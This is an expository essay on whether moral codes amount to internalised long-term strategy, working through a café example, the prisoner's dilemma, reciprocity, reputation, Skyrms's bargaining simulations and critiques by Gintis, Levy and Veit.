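# Are moral codes internalised long-term strategy?

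## What the claim says and what its opponents deny

A moral code is the set of rules that a group treats as binding on everyone, whatever outsiders think of them. Some philosophers, evolutionary biologists, economists and psychologists hold that these rules are strategies, meaning plans that fix what an agent does in every situation it may meet with others. On their account, the rules benefit those who follow them over a lifetime, and children adopt them before understanding why. An older tradition holds that morality and self-interest differ in kind. Its defenders may grant that honesty usually benefits the honest person, but they deny that this makes honesty right.

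A traveller eats lunch at a café in a town she will never visit again. The owner is in the kitchen and nobody else is about, so the traveller could leave without paying. She leaves the money on the table anyway.

Her long-term interest, or prudence, is whatever is best for her over her whole life, judged by her own goals. She seems to have just acted against it, though she lost only the price of a lunch. Nobody will reward her for paying, and nobody would have caught her if she had walked out. Anyone who thinks morality is good strategy needs to explain why she paid.

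### Two statements of the claim

In *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007), the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander argued that morality supplies heuristics, simple rules that people use in place of full calculation. Following them, he wrote, produces "the best expected outcome, for each of us, over the course of our lives", within the limits that other people set. This is consistent with the café example, because an expected outcome is an average over what might happen, so the best available rule can still lose money on a particular afternoon. The best rules also depend on what everybody else does. For example, a habit of trust may ruin someone who lives among thieves, even if it benefits people whose neighbours keep their word.

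The evolution in his title is mainly cultural, by which he means change in belief over time. People learn more often from friends and acquaintances than from strangers, and he holds that this kind of social structure is the main reason moral theories have the form they do.

J. McKenzie Alexander promises the best expected outcome for each person, but shortly afterwards describes moral heuristics as leaving most people sufficiently satisfied most of the time. The second claim is weaker and much easier to believe, but it doesn't give everyone a self-interested reason to behave. A code could satisfy nine people in ten even if the tenth would do better by breaking it.

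A bolder version of the claim covers all intelligent social agents, not just humans. It holds that some set of maxims serves the long-term interest of every such agent, even when following a maxim goes against the agent's immediate interest. On this view, a moral code is such a set of maxims, especially when the incentive to follow it comes from the approval and disapproval of other agents who follow it. There is then a best code, which may differ from the local one, and a person may rightly break local convention when the two conflict.

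J. McKenzie Alexander tries to explain the moral codes people have. The universal version of the claim is about which code any agent ought to have. It is far easier to refute, because a single agent whose goals are strange enough, or who is strong enough to ignore disapproval, would be a counterexample.

### Three readings

The claim that morality is long-term strategy can mean three things. On the function reading, moral codes spread because they were beneficial. On the motive reading, people follow moral codes in order to gain. On the justification reading, moral codes bind people because they are beneficial. As the café example shows, each reading can be true while the other two are false, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to argue for one and then assume another.

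Suppose the traveller grew up in a village where people who settled their debts found credit and willing partners, so others copied them and the rule of paying for what one takes spread. She absorbed the rule as a child. Far from home, she pays because the owner cooked her a meal and should have his money. The rule's function is to benefit those who follow it, and it spread for that reason, but she isn't seeking any benefit. And if leaving without paying is wrong because of the owner's claim on her, her own prospects have nothing to do with why it is wrong.

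In a different version of the case, a conquering army imposed the rule on the traveller's village, and the rule has since harmed the villagers more than it has helped them. She pays because she dreads a scene at the door. The motive reading is then true of her, but the function reading is false of the rule. The justification reading is also false if she would owe the money even if she dreaded nothing.

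The justification reading can be true on its own. Imagine a case in which the army still spread the rule by force, but following it became advantageous once the villagers took up trade. People who look for safe chances to cheat now misjudge them so often that anyone does best by always paying. In this case, that is why the traveller ought to pay, although she has never thought about it and pays out of sympathy for the owner. A critic will ask why a reason for having the rule is also a reason for following it on the one afternoon when breaking it is safe. The question is fair, and the justification reading depends on the answer.

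The motive reading resembles a more general view, psychological egoism. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, defines this as the thesis that people always act, deep down, from what they perceive to be their own self-interest. His example is Pam, who risks her life to pull Jim out of a burning office building. An egoist holds that Pam was ultimately seeking some benefit for herself, whether she knew it or not. The view is hard to test because it allows for motives people are unaware of, so asking Pam or the traveller will not settle the matter.

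### Why a rule's function does not reveal the motive

The function of a trait, as the term is used here, is the reason it spread, while a motive is what moves an individual to act. Evolutionary models bear directly on function and only indirectly on motive, as O'Connor (2019) explains in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*. An organism's psychology affects its reproductive success only through its behaviour, so a model may show that selection favours helping under certain conditions without identifying the psychological trait behind it. Sympathy, habit, fear of God and cold calculation could each lead a person to give the same amount of money.

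To find the motive, researchers need evidence about actual minds. O'Connor cites evidence, relevant to the traveller, that sociopaths reason and learn perfectly well but fail at ordinary moral conduct because of emotional deficits. If moral conduct were a matter of working out one's own advantage, good reasoning ought to be enough for it, so this evidence counts against a calculating form of the motive reading. It does not refute egoism altogether, since an egoist can say that ordinary people pay to escape the guilt that a sociopath does not feel. People also internalise norms, roughly meaning that they come to follow a rule for its own sake, whatever sanctions they expect.

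The same distinction separates two meanings of "altruism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* defines psychological altruism as caring about the welfare of others and deliberately benefiting them for their own sake. Biological altruism requires no mind. According to the encyclopedia's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it benefits others and reduces its own fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case because they leave no offspring and spend their lives caring for the queen's.

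Whether helping leaves the helper worse off depends on the period over which one measures its effects. A vampire bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days, and bats that have fed regurgitate blood for members of their group that have not. They share more readily with bats that have recently shared with them. The donor loses part of a meal that night but may well gain over its lifetime, in which case its conduct was never biologically altruistic in the stricter, lifetime sense. A defender of the function reading who has individual gain in mind thinks that most moral conduct is like this. But the mechanism needs repeated meetings. Helping someone you will never meet again brings no return, so on this view the payment at the café must be a by-product of a rule that benefits its follower in other situations.

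Such conduct can be altruistic even if it benefits the individual in the long run. The bat's lifetime balance is a fact about consequences, so it does not show what the traveller intends when she pays. She can benefit over her life from being the kind of person who pays, while thinking at the table only that the owner should have his money.

Fitness also differs from long-term interest. The traveller may not want children, so a rule could raise her expected number of offspring while working against her own goals. A rule could also make her life go well but leave no descendants to carry it on. Even if the biology is right, then, a biological version of the function reading does not show that morality is best for each person.

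### Where the opponents aim

*The Definition of Morality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a descriptive and a normative sense of "morality". Used descriptively, the word refers to codes of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. Used normatively, it refers to the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. An anthropologist can report that the people of the town expect diners to pay without committing herself to paying, whereas someone who accepts that diners ought to pay has made that commitment. Cognitive scientists have typically studied morality in the descriptive sense, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

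The function and motive readings are descriptive claims about why moral codes spread and why people keep them, and evidence can count for or against them. The justification reading concerns what people ought to do. Defenders of the older tradition attack this reading, and they usually deny the motive reading as well, at least as an account of people at their best. They can accept the function reading and the whole evolutionary history, and still maintain that the traveller owes the money because the owner fed her.

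Opponents object to the universal version because universal acceptance isn't enough to make a code moral. Every rational agent might accept a code of prudence, with rules about saving for old age and not eating too much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on the definition of morality, that would not by itself make prudence part of morality. A moral code needs some further feature, such as a kind of impartiality, or the function of making it possible for people to live together. Defenders of the universal version can reply that their maxims serve this function, since they govern dealings with others and other agents enforce them. Opponents will insist on impartiality. On their view, the owner's loss is itself a reason not to leave, and it would be just as strong a reason if he could never do anything about it.

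Some psychologists try to settle the question by definition. Joshua Greene defines morality as a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals enjoy the benefits of cooperation, and Jonathan Haidt similarly defines it in terms of regulating self-interest to make cooperative societies possible. These definitions make the function reading true almost automatically. But some actual moral codes don't support cooperation. Greene and Haidt could answer that a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, though it pumps badly. That answer may be enough to defend the definitions, but it doesn't support the justification reading, since someone who learns what a code is for has not yet learned why she should obey it.

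Some critics doubt the function reading for reasons partly independent of the quarrel over justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evolutionary biology, the capacity for moral judgement might be a side effect of general intelligence rather than something that natural selection favoured for its own benefits. Or selection may have favoured the capacity while the content of some judgements comes from reflection, much as the content of physics does. Possible examples are the belief in equal human dignity and the belief that the suffering of distant strangers gives everyone a reason to help. The further claim that reflection discovers moral truths is disputed, because philosophers disagree about whether there are any. The explanation also need not be the same for every rule, so the duty to pay for lunch could have spread because of its payoffs even if the duty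 to people on another continent did not.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the conflict between individual and joint gain. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
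|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (mutual cooperation) | 1 (being exploited) |
| Defect | 4 (temptation) | 2 (mutual defection) |

In a single game, only the order of the payoffs matters. If the players meet repeatedly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition that the average of the temptation and exploitation payoffs is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Otherwise the players could do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here the average is 2.5, which is below 3.

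The café roughly fits the table. The owner cooperates by serving a decent lunch on trust, and the traveller cooperates by paying. He has made his choice by the time she has eaten, so she chooses between 4 for leaving without paying and 3 for paying. The numbers measure material gain, or fitness in a biological model, and exclude her feelings about him. If she cares enough about him, she prefers to pay, and by her own goals she faces no dilemma.

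A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

The replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978, are equations for how each strategy's share of a large population changes over time. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when its payoff is below.

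The equations describe inheritance, where payoffs are offspring. They also describe a simple kind of imitation, in which each person compares her payoff with that of someone picked at random and, if the other person did better, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. The equations therefore suit both biological and cultural versions of the function reading.

Applied to the table, they give a bleak answer. Let *p* be the share of cooperators, and let people meet at random. A cooperator earns 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average, and a defector earns 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. The defector is ahead by exactly 1 at every value of *p*. The population average is 2 + *p*, so the share of cooperators changes at the rate

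d*p*/d*t* = *p*[(1 + 2*p*) − (2 + *p*)]/(2 + *p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*)/(2 + *p*),

which is negative whenever both types are present. Counted in generations, with these payoffs as the whole of fitness, a population that begins half cooperative is 40 per cent cooperative after one generation, 30 per cent after two and about 21 per cent after three. The average payoff sinks from 2.5 towards 2 as the defectors take over. A population with no defectors at all would stay as it was, but any small share of them starts the slide.

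This result depends largely on people meeting at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism uses a table of the same shape to show that altruists can win if they meet one another often enough. Suppose that a fraction *r* of each person's meetings are with her own type and the rest are random. With the payoffs above, the cooperator's lead over the defector is then *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1, and cooperation spreads once *r* exceeds one half. Kinship can bring people of the same type together in this way. Repeated games, in which the same players expect to meet again, help cooperators differently, because players can respond to each other's earlier choices.

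The café offers neither. The traveller eats wherever she happens to stop, and the owner will have no later round to respond in. Taken alone, her payment loses her one point and gains her nothing. If paying is good strategy, she must recover that point elsewhere in her life.

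## How moral conduct can pay: repetition, reputation and fair division

A local who eats at the same café every Friday has a reason to pay that the traveller lacks. If she leaves without paying today, the owner can turn her away next week. Whether that is reason enough depends on how likely she is to come back.

### Meeting again

Suppose the local and the owner play the prisoner's dilemma every Friday, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. After each meal there is a chance *w* that they will meet for another. Both follow a strategy of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. If neither defects, she can expect a total of

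3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

If she leaves without paying, she gets 4 today and 2 at every later meeting, for a total of

4 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that paying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*w*, so *w* must be at least one half. In any prisoner's dilemma, the minimum chance of meeting again is the temptation payoff minus the payoff for mutual cooperation, divided by the temptation payoff minus the payoff for mutual defection. Here that is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one half. This is a modest requirement, because with a chance of one half after every meal, the two will meet only twice on average.

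The owner's threat is believable because, once each expects the other to defect, neither can do better than to defect too. But the argument fails if both know which meal will be the last. Neither has any reason to cooperate at that meal, so neither has anything to lose by defecting at the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meal. Cooperation depends on there always being a chance of another meeting, so a long acquaintance with a known end isn't enough, at least among people who reason that far ahead.

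The biologist Robert Trivers applied this kind of reasoning to natural selection in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer who runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning with him. If the man he saves later rescues him at the same odds, each has exchanged a one-in-two risk of death for two risks of one in twenty, and both are far better off. A man who accepts rescue and never attempts one would do better still, so selection favours helping only if people withhold help from those who don't return it.

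The condition is simple when helping takes *c* from the helper and gives the other person *b*. Two people who help each other in every round each gain *b* − *c* per round, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in all. Someone who takes help once and gives none gets *b* and then nothing. Helping is therefore the better strategy when *w*, the chance of meeting again, exceeds *c*/*b*. In the café game, cooperating takes 1 from a player and gives the other 2, so the threshold is again one half.

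### Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent retaliation is a harsh strategy, and real people forgive. To find out which strategies do well against a variety of opponents, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played one another in matches of 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the result and ran a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew it was the program to beat.

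Tit for tat succeeded without ever outscoring an opponent within a match. At best it drew level, but it did so at high scores, while more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores. In the first tournament, the top eight entries were all programs that never defected first.

Tit for tat's score in a tournament depends on who else enters, so it is not the best strategy in general, though people often describe it that way. Axelrod noted that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but when somebody entered it in the second, it came twenty-fourth. Tit for tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and with the café payoffs each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

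The tournaments also don't show how reciprocity gets started among people who don't practise it. Suppose a population contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, who meet at random, and that *w* is 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each over their dealings, and two defectors earn 20 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 22 and the tit-for-tat player 19. If *x* is the share of tit-for-tat players, they do better than the defectors when 30*x* + 19(1 − *x*) > 22*x* + 20(1 − *x*), which holds once *x* exceeds one ninth, and below that share reciprocity dies out.

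Defectors always gain ground in single games, but repetition lets a village of reciprocators resist a few cheats. A village of cheats can also resist a few reciprocators, unless the reciprocators deal mostly with one another. So the function reading can't rest only on the claim that reciprocity benefits reciprocators, because whether it does depends on how many there already are.

### A good name

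Plenty of decent conduct benefits people who will never be able to return it. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), the biologist Richard Alexander (not J. McKenzie Alexander) proposed indirect reciprocity as an explanation. The return comes from third parties who saw or heard about the good deed and prefer to help those who help others. He regarded moral systems as systems of indirect reciprocity.

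Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund turned the idea into a model in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998). They paired individuals at random, one as a possible donor and one as a recipient, so that the same two were unlikely to meet again. A donor's public score rose by one point when she helped and fell by one when she refused. Each strategy set the lowest score at which a recipient would get help. In their simulations, strategies that discriminated in this way could take over and sustain cooperation for long periods, but cooperation didn't always last. When nearly everybody is helpful, those who help indiscriminately do as well as those who check scores, and once the checkers become rare, defectors can return.

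The condition for this to work resembles the one for direct dealings, except that the chance of being known replaces the chance of meeting again. Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that everyone helps unless they know the recipient is a defector. Helpers then gain *b* − *c* for each favour given and received. A lone defector gives no help and receives it only from those who don't know his reputation, so he gains *b*(1 − *q*). Helpers do better when *q* > *c*/*b*.

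Under a simple score, someone who refuses to help a notorious cheat loses a point, just as she would for refusing a decent person. She damages her own reputation even though refusing cheats keeps the system going. To avoid this, observers need to know why she refused, which requires knowing the cheat's history too. People can share this information by talking, but they can also lie or spread mistakes. This makes little difference to the traveller, because nobody sees her at the table. Her *q* is therefore close to zero, and her reputation at home is safe whatever she does.

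Reputation can also determine who gets to take part in a venture. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber developed this idea, known as partner choice, in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013). They compare social life to a market in which people compete to be chosen as partners. People who take too much lose partners to fairer rivals, and people who give away too much gain less than they could. Competition therefore favours those who share the gains impartially.

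To see why the division would be equal, imagine two people who catch ten fish together in a village of equally good fishers. If one insists on seven, the other can leave and find a partner who will settle for five. If she would lose one fish by looking for a new partner, she will accept four but no fewer. The less she would lose by leaving, the closer the split comes to five each. A better fisher, whom everybody wants as a partner, can hold out for more than five. On this account, fairness means equal shares for equal contributors and larger shares for those who contribute more, which is close to what many people believe about pay. Uncomfortably, it also implies that a person whom nobody else wants will have to accept very little.

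### Dividing a cake

In the fishing example, people can walk away from a bad bargain. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether equal division could become the custom even if nobody chose their partners. He used a game devised by the mathematician John Nash, in which two people each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

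In experiments, almost everybody asks for half. Standard game theory does not explain why, because a 70–30 split is just as much a Nash equilibrium. If you know that the other person will demand 70 per cent, the best you can do is demand 30.

Skyrms treated the question as one about evolution, and applied the replicator dynamics to a population that plays the game over and over. If everybody demands half, any other demand does worse, and half is the only demand with this property. But mixed populations can also be stable. Suppose that half the people demand one third of the cake and half demand two thirds. The modest ones always get their third. The greedy ones get two thirds when they meet a modest person and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average one third. A newcomer who demands half gets it only when she meets a modest person, so she averages one quarter. This is less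 than everyone else gets, and her strategy disappears. The population therefore continues to average a third of the cake each, although everyone would get half if they all demanded half.

Simulations can estimate how often a population ends up in such a trap. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, J. McKenzie Alexander and Brian Skyrms (1999) ran the replicator dynamics 100,000 times from random starting points, with ten dimes to divide. Equal division took over in 62,209 runs. Most of the rest ended in a mixture of people who demanded four dimes and people who demanded six.

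That makes fair division more likely than not, which is a modest result. It becomes stronger if people occasionally try a random demand. The population will then eventually leave the four–six trap, and in the very long run it will spend nearly all its time at equal division. But Alexander and Skyrms pointed out that leaving could take a long time, because in a population of 10,000, about 1,334 of those who demand six would have to try demanding five at the same moment.

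A tendency for like to meet like helps much more. Assume again that a fraction *r* of each person's meetings are with her own type and the rest are random. In the population divided between modest people, who demand one third, and greedy people, who demand two thirds, the greedy now meet each other more often, so their numbers fall until half their meetings are again with modest people. A newcomer who demands half also meets modest people half the time, and she succeeds in those meetings and in the fraction *r* with her own type. She averages (½ + *r*)/2, which is more than one third when *r* exceeds one sixth. Fair division therefore requires far less sorting than cooperation in the single prisoner's dilemma, which needed *r* to exceed one half.

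Skyrms's early model assumed the sorting. Alexander and Skyrms produced it from the more ordinary assumption that people deal with their neighbours. They placed 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid. In each generation, everyone played the game with her eight neighbours, then copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had done better than she had. To check that the neighbourhoods were responsible for the result, they also ran a version in which every player got a new random set of "neighbours" each generation. The table shows how many runs ended in each state.

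| Final demands (out of ten) | Strangers, replicator dynamics (100,000 runs) | Fixed neighbours (10,000 runs) | Random neighbours (10,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 9,972 | 6,833 |
| 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 26 | 2,560 |
| 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 0 | 550 |
| 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 0 | 54 |
| 1 and 9 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed neighbours, fair division won more than 99 per cent of the time and took about 16 generations on average, whereas the replicator dynamics took 46 to settle. The figures were nearly identical under a gentler rule of imitation, in which players copied any more successful neighbour with a probability that depended on that neighbour's success. With random neighbours, fair division won in about 68 per cent of runs. Keeping the same neighbours therefore matters much more than the way people imitate.

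A patch of fair players spreads because of what players earn at its border. A player just outside the patch who demands six collects at most 30, from five neighbours on his own side who all demand four, and gets nothing from the three fair players opposite. Those fair players collect 35 each, and the ones behind them collect 40, so against players who demand six the border can only move outwards. A player who demands nine can briefly do better, collecting 45 from five neighbours who demand one. But his neighbours then copy him, the new nines get nothing from one another, and the fair players soon regain the ground. In the paper's words, "Justice is contagious", provided that there is a small cluster of fair players to start.

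J. McKenzie Alexander extended this work in *The Structural Evolution of Morality*. He applied five kinds of model to cooperation, trust, fairness and retaliation, which Veit counts as twenty combinations in *Modeling Morality* (2019). The simplest was the replicator dynamics. In the other four, people had fixed neighbours, mostly local ties with a few long-distance ones, a limited number of random ties, or the freedom to change whom they dealt with. Alexander also varied how people learned. In one version they copied the most successful person in the whole population, even if they had never dealt with that person. Levy criticises these models in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality* (2011), but he grants that their populations show a remarkable tendency to settle on the equal split.

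Levy objects that the players are identical, that neither needs the cake more than the other, and that neither baked it. Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to divide a windfall that nobody has any claim to. Many norms of distribution depend on who did the work and who is in need, and Levy doubts that a model with those features would still lead to anything like equal shares. This seems right. The 99 per cent figure helps to explain why people split a windfall equally, but it does not explain the rule that a worker deserves her wages, for which partner choice is the more promising account.

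The results also depend on treating evolution as cultural. In *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (1999), Tennant assumed that people inherit their demands through genes and got very different results from Skyrms's. Skyrms, in *Reply to critics* (1999), defended the replicator dynamics as a model of cultural evolution by imitation. On that interpretation, fair dealing can spread without genes for it, but only if people notice who is doing well and copy them.

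### Too many stable outcomes

The folk theorem makes repetition look less favourable to morality than it has so far. Roughly, the theorem is that if players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself alone. In the café game, each player can guarantee herself 2 by always defecting, so any arrangement that gives both players more than 2 on average can be stable.

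Many such arrangements are unfair. Suppose the owner serves the local a decent lunch on two Fridays out of three, and on the third takes her money and brings an empty plate. If she ever refuses to pay, he stops serving her decent lunches for good. She averages (3 + 3 + 1)/3, or about 2.3, and he averages about 3.3. If the chance of another meeting is 0.9, she does better by paying, even on the day of the empty plate, than by refusing and getting 2 from then on. Neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone, so the threat that supported honest dealing can also sustain extortion.

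Larger groups can sustain worse customs in the same way. A village might forbid trade with a certain family and shun anyone who breaks the rule. A villager might gain a little by trading with the outcasts, but she would lose her dealings with everyone else, so she obeys. The other villagers obey for the same reason, and quite possibly all of them dislike the rule.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a moral code from payoffs alone. Vile codes can be just as stable as good ones, and each person can do best by following them as things stand. The function reading still holds, since a cruel custom is a moral code in the descriptive sense and people do follow such customs for their own good. The justification reading is harder to defend. If a rule binds people because following it is to their advantage, then the villagers ought to shun the family.

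Skyrms's approach offers a partial answer, because it lists the equilibria and gives the odds of reaching each one. Equal division and the four–six trap are both stable, but a population is far more likely to reach equal division, especially when neighbours bargain with each other. However, those odds come from starting each run at a random point. No human society began that way, and a village that already has an outcast family, for example, starts in the trap.

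### Toy games

In his review of J. McKenzie Alexander's book, the economist Herbert Gintis agreed that moral conduct generally benefits those who practise it, but thought all of Alexander's arguments for this were wrong. His most important objection was that Alexander assumes, without argument, that morality is purely cultural, whereas Gintis holds that genes and culture shaped it together. He also complained that the models are toy games with "only a tenuous relationship to social reality". He singled out the chapter on retaliation, which concerns the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Alexander showed six ways people might come to reject low but positive offers. Gintis replied that almost any model can produce this result with enough special assumptions. He would have preferred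 a study of the experiments on cooperation and punishment, and of biologists' and economists' models of how norms of fairness evolve.

Gintis also considered many of the simulations unnecessary. Under the replicator dynamics, every stable equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, so when a game has only one, as the prisoner's dilemma does, solving it shows where a population will end up. Dividing a cake has many Nash equilibria, and nobody could have worked out the figure of 62,209 runs from a list of them. The theorem also assumes that people meet at random, and Alexander built most of his models to show what happens when they don't.

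The charge that the models are unrealistic is harder to answer. Alexander would probably say that he never claimed they were enough. By Veit's account, he concedes that evolutionary game theory can't explain morality alone, partly because a model of behaviour leaves out moral motives. Veit says Alexander wants to combine it with experimental psychology and the study of how people with limited reasoning ability make decisions. Alexander could add that his results hold under many different assumptions. Fairness emerged on several other kinds of network as well as on a grid, so the particular arrangement probably isn't what produces it.

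Veit is more confident in the models than their maker is. He accepts that we can learn little about the real world from any one of the twenty, but thinks that together they support the claim that social structure matters greatly to the evolution of morality. Yet he admits that agreement among models only shows what happens in models. Applying their results to real people requires evidence that those people resemble the simulated ones in the relevant ways. He gives the example of a popular explanation that such evidence can overturn, that humans learned to cooperate by hunting big game together. Findings about early human diets suggest that hunting was a poorer way to get food than gathering. If so, the explanation assumed the wrong payoffs, and shared care of children may have had the right ones.

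Gintis is right that Alexander did too little empirical work. Veit mentions only two experiments that Alexander discusses in support of his evolutionary explanations, which is thin evidence for a claim about the origins of morality. But a toy model can still refute a claim that something is impossible. The simulations show that people who merely copy success can arrive at fair dealing, and in some settings almost always do, which a sceptic could previously have denied. They cannot show whether humans actually got there that way, which is a historical question.

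### What the results depend on

All of these mechanisms work only if a person's conduct affects how others later treat her. In direct dealings, that depends on the chance *w* that the same two people will meet again. When *w* falls below *c*/*b*, as it does for somebody about to leave town for good, reciprocity gives her no reason to behave. Reputation can still give her one if enough people find out what she did. Partner choice needs both information and future dealings, since a fair dealer gains nothing if potential partners can't tell her from a cheat or have no further ventures to offer. Even in direct dealings, each player must be able to see what the other did, since an owner can't turn away a customer who left without paying if he doesn't know which one it was.

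Patience matters as much as the chance of meeting again. In the café calculation, a point next week was worth as much as a point today. If the local instead values next week's point at only 60 per cent of today's, perhaps because she is short of money, then *w* multiplied by 0.6 has to reach one half. A chance of 0.8 would have been ample before, but now it gives 0.48, so she does better to walk out. The same rule can therefore benefit a poor or desperate person less than a comfortable one.

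Finally, the parties must be able to hurt each other roughly equally by withdrawing cooperation. A landlord, for example, may do nearly as well out of open conflict with a tenant as out of fair dealing. If mutual defection brings him 2.8 and the tenant 2, the minimum chance of future dealings needed to keep him honest rises from one half to (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.8), or about 0.83. If it brings him 3 or more, no chance of future dealings is high enough, because the tenant can no longer make him worse off by withdrawing cooperation.

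## Why following a rule can pay better than calculating each case

Reciprocity and reputation give the traveller no reason to pay for her lunch, but she may still do best over her life by following a rule of paying for what she takes, rather than working out each time whether paying benefits her. Calculating could leave her worse off than the rule because she makes mistakes, or because thinking takes time and effort. Even if she calculated perfectly and effortlessly, other people might prefer not to deal with her.

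### Mistakes about who will return

J. McKenzie Alexander bases his case for moral heuristics on bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited time, information and reasoning power. He treats moral principles and sentiments as "fast and frugal heuristics", which need little information and give a quick answer. A fielder can catch a ball without computing its path by running so that the ball stays at the same angle in his view. On this account, a person similarly avoids calculation when she pays for her meals because she would be ashamed not to.

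Whether the rule beats calculation depends on how often someone who calculates each case makes mistakes, and how much she loses by them. Take a diner who isn't sure whether she will become a regular. If she does, each meal has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another. With an owner who never forgives, paying every time then brings her a total of 30 points, and leaving without paying brings 22. She therefore loses 8 points if she mistakes a lasting relationship for a single meeting, and 1 point if she makes the opposite mistake. She should pay whenever the chance that she will become a regular exceeds one in nine.

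Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby made this argument in *Evolution of Direct Reciprocity under Uncertainty Can Explain Human Generosity in One-Shot Encounters* (2011). They simulated agents who met some partners once and others many times, and who had only unreliable clues to tell them apart. Selection produced agents who cooperated even when the clues suggested a single meeting. *Predictable and predictive emotions* connects the idea with proverbs such as "you always meet twice in a lifetime".

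The argument is better at explaining generosity towards probable strangers than at explaining why anyone would follow a rule. A diner who knows the one-in-nine threshold and judges the odds well will do at least as well as someone who always pays. If she is 95 per cent sure that she won't be back, she should keep her money. A defender can say that selection set people's threshold when they seldom travelled far and a stranger was quite likely to turn up again. That may be true, but her payment is still a mistake by her own goals, even if the habit was useful to her ancestors.

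The case for a rule is stronger if people misjudge the odds in their own favour. Someone who takes every chance she considers safe gains nothing overall if one in nine turns out to be unsafe. A diner who is short of money is not the best judge of which chances are safe.

The difference between losing 8 and losing 1 also depends on the owner being unforgiving. Suppose instead that he plays tit for tat, and that the diner can change her conduct once she learns she is a regular. She leaves without paying the first time, pays for one bad lunch the next, and is then back on good terms. Her total is 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2, only 0.8 less than if she had paid from the start. Cheating first now has the higher expected payoff unless her chance of becoming a regular exceeds five in nine. Zimmermann and Efferson raised this kind of objection in *One-Shot Reciprocity under Error Management Is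 Unbiased and Fragile* (2017). In their analysis, cooperation in single meetings no longer evolved reliably once agents could respond to new information about how long a relationship would last.

### The price of a complicated strategy

Brains use energy and learning takes time, so a simple strategy has an advantage over a complicated one that does equally well in the game. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton try to explain why people are altruistic or spiteful by studying what happens when these costs affect selection.

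They started from earlier models in which selection acts on what players want. Each player maximises her own payoff plus α times the other player's. A positive α makes her altruistic, a negative α makes her spiteful, and zero makes her selfish. In a simple version of the game, each player chooses a level of effort *a* and receives

*a*(κ*a*′ + 1 − *a*),

where *a*′ is the other player's effort. When κ is positive, each player's effort helps the other, as with a beekeeper and a fruit grower who live side by side. When κ is negative, they get in each other's way, like two fishers on a small lake.

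If κ is 0.5, two selfish players each choose an effort of 0.67 and earn 0.444. The economist Alex Possajennikov had shown that selection among such preferences leads to α = κ/(2 − κ), which is one third in this case. Players who care that much about each other choose 0.75 and earn 0.469. Caring is stable because the other player knows about it and responds by working harder. If κ is −0.5, α is −0.2, so selection produces mild spite, and both players earn 0.156, slightly less than the 0.160 they would earn if both were selfish.

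These models leave out players who stick to one action regardless of what anyone else wants. When DiGiovanni and colleagues added such players, and slightly reduced the payoff of anyone who worked out a best response, concern for others was no longer stable, however small the reduction. In a single game, the only stable strategy was to follow a fixed rule of doing what selfish players would do, which did better than calculating.

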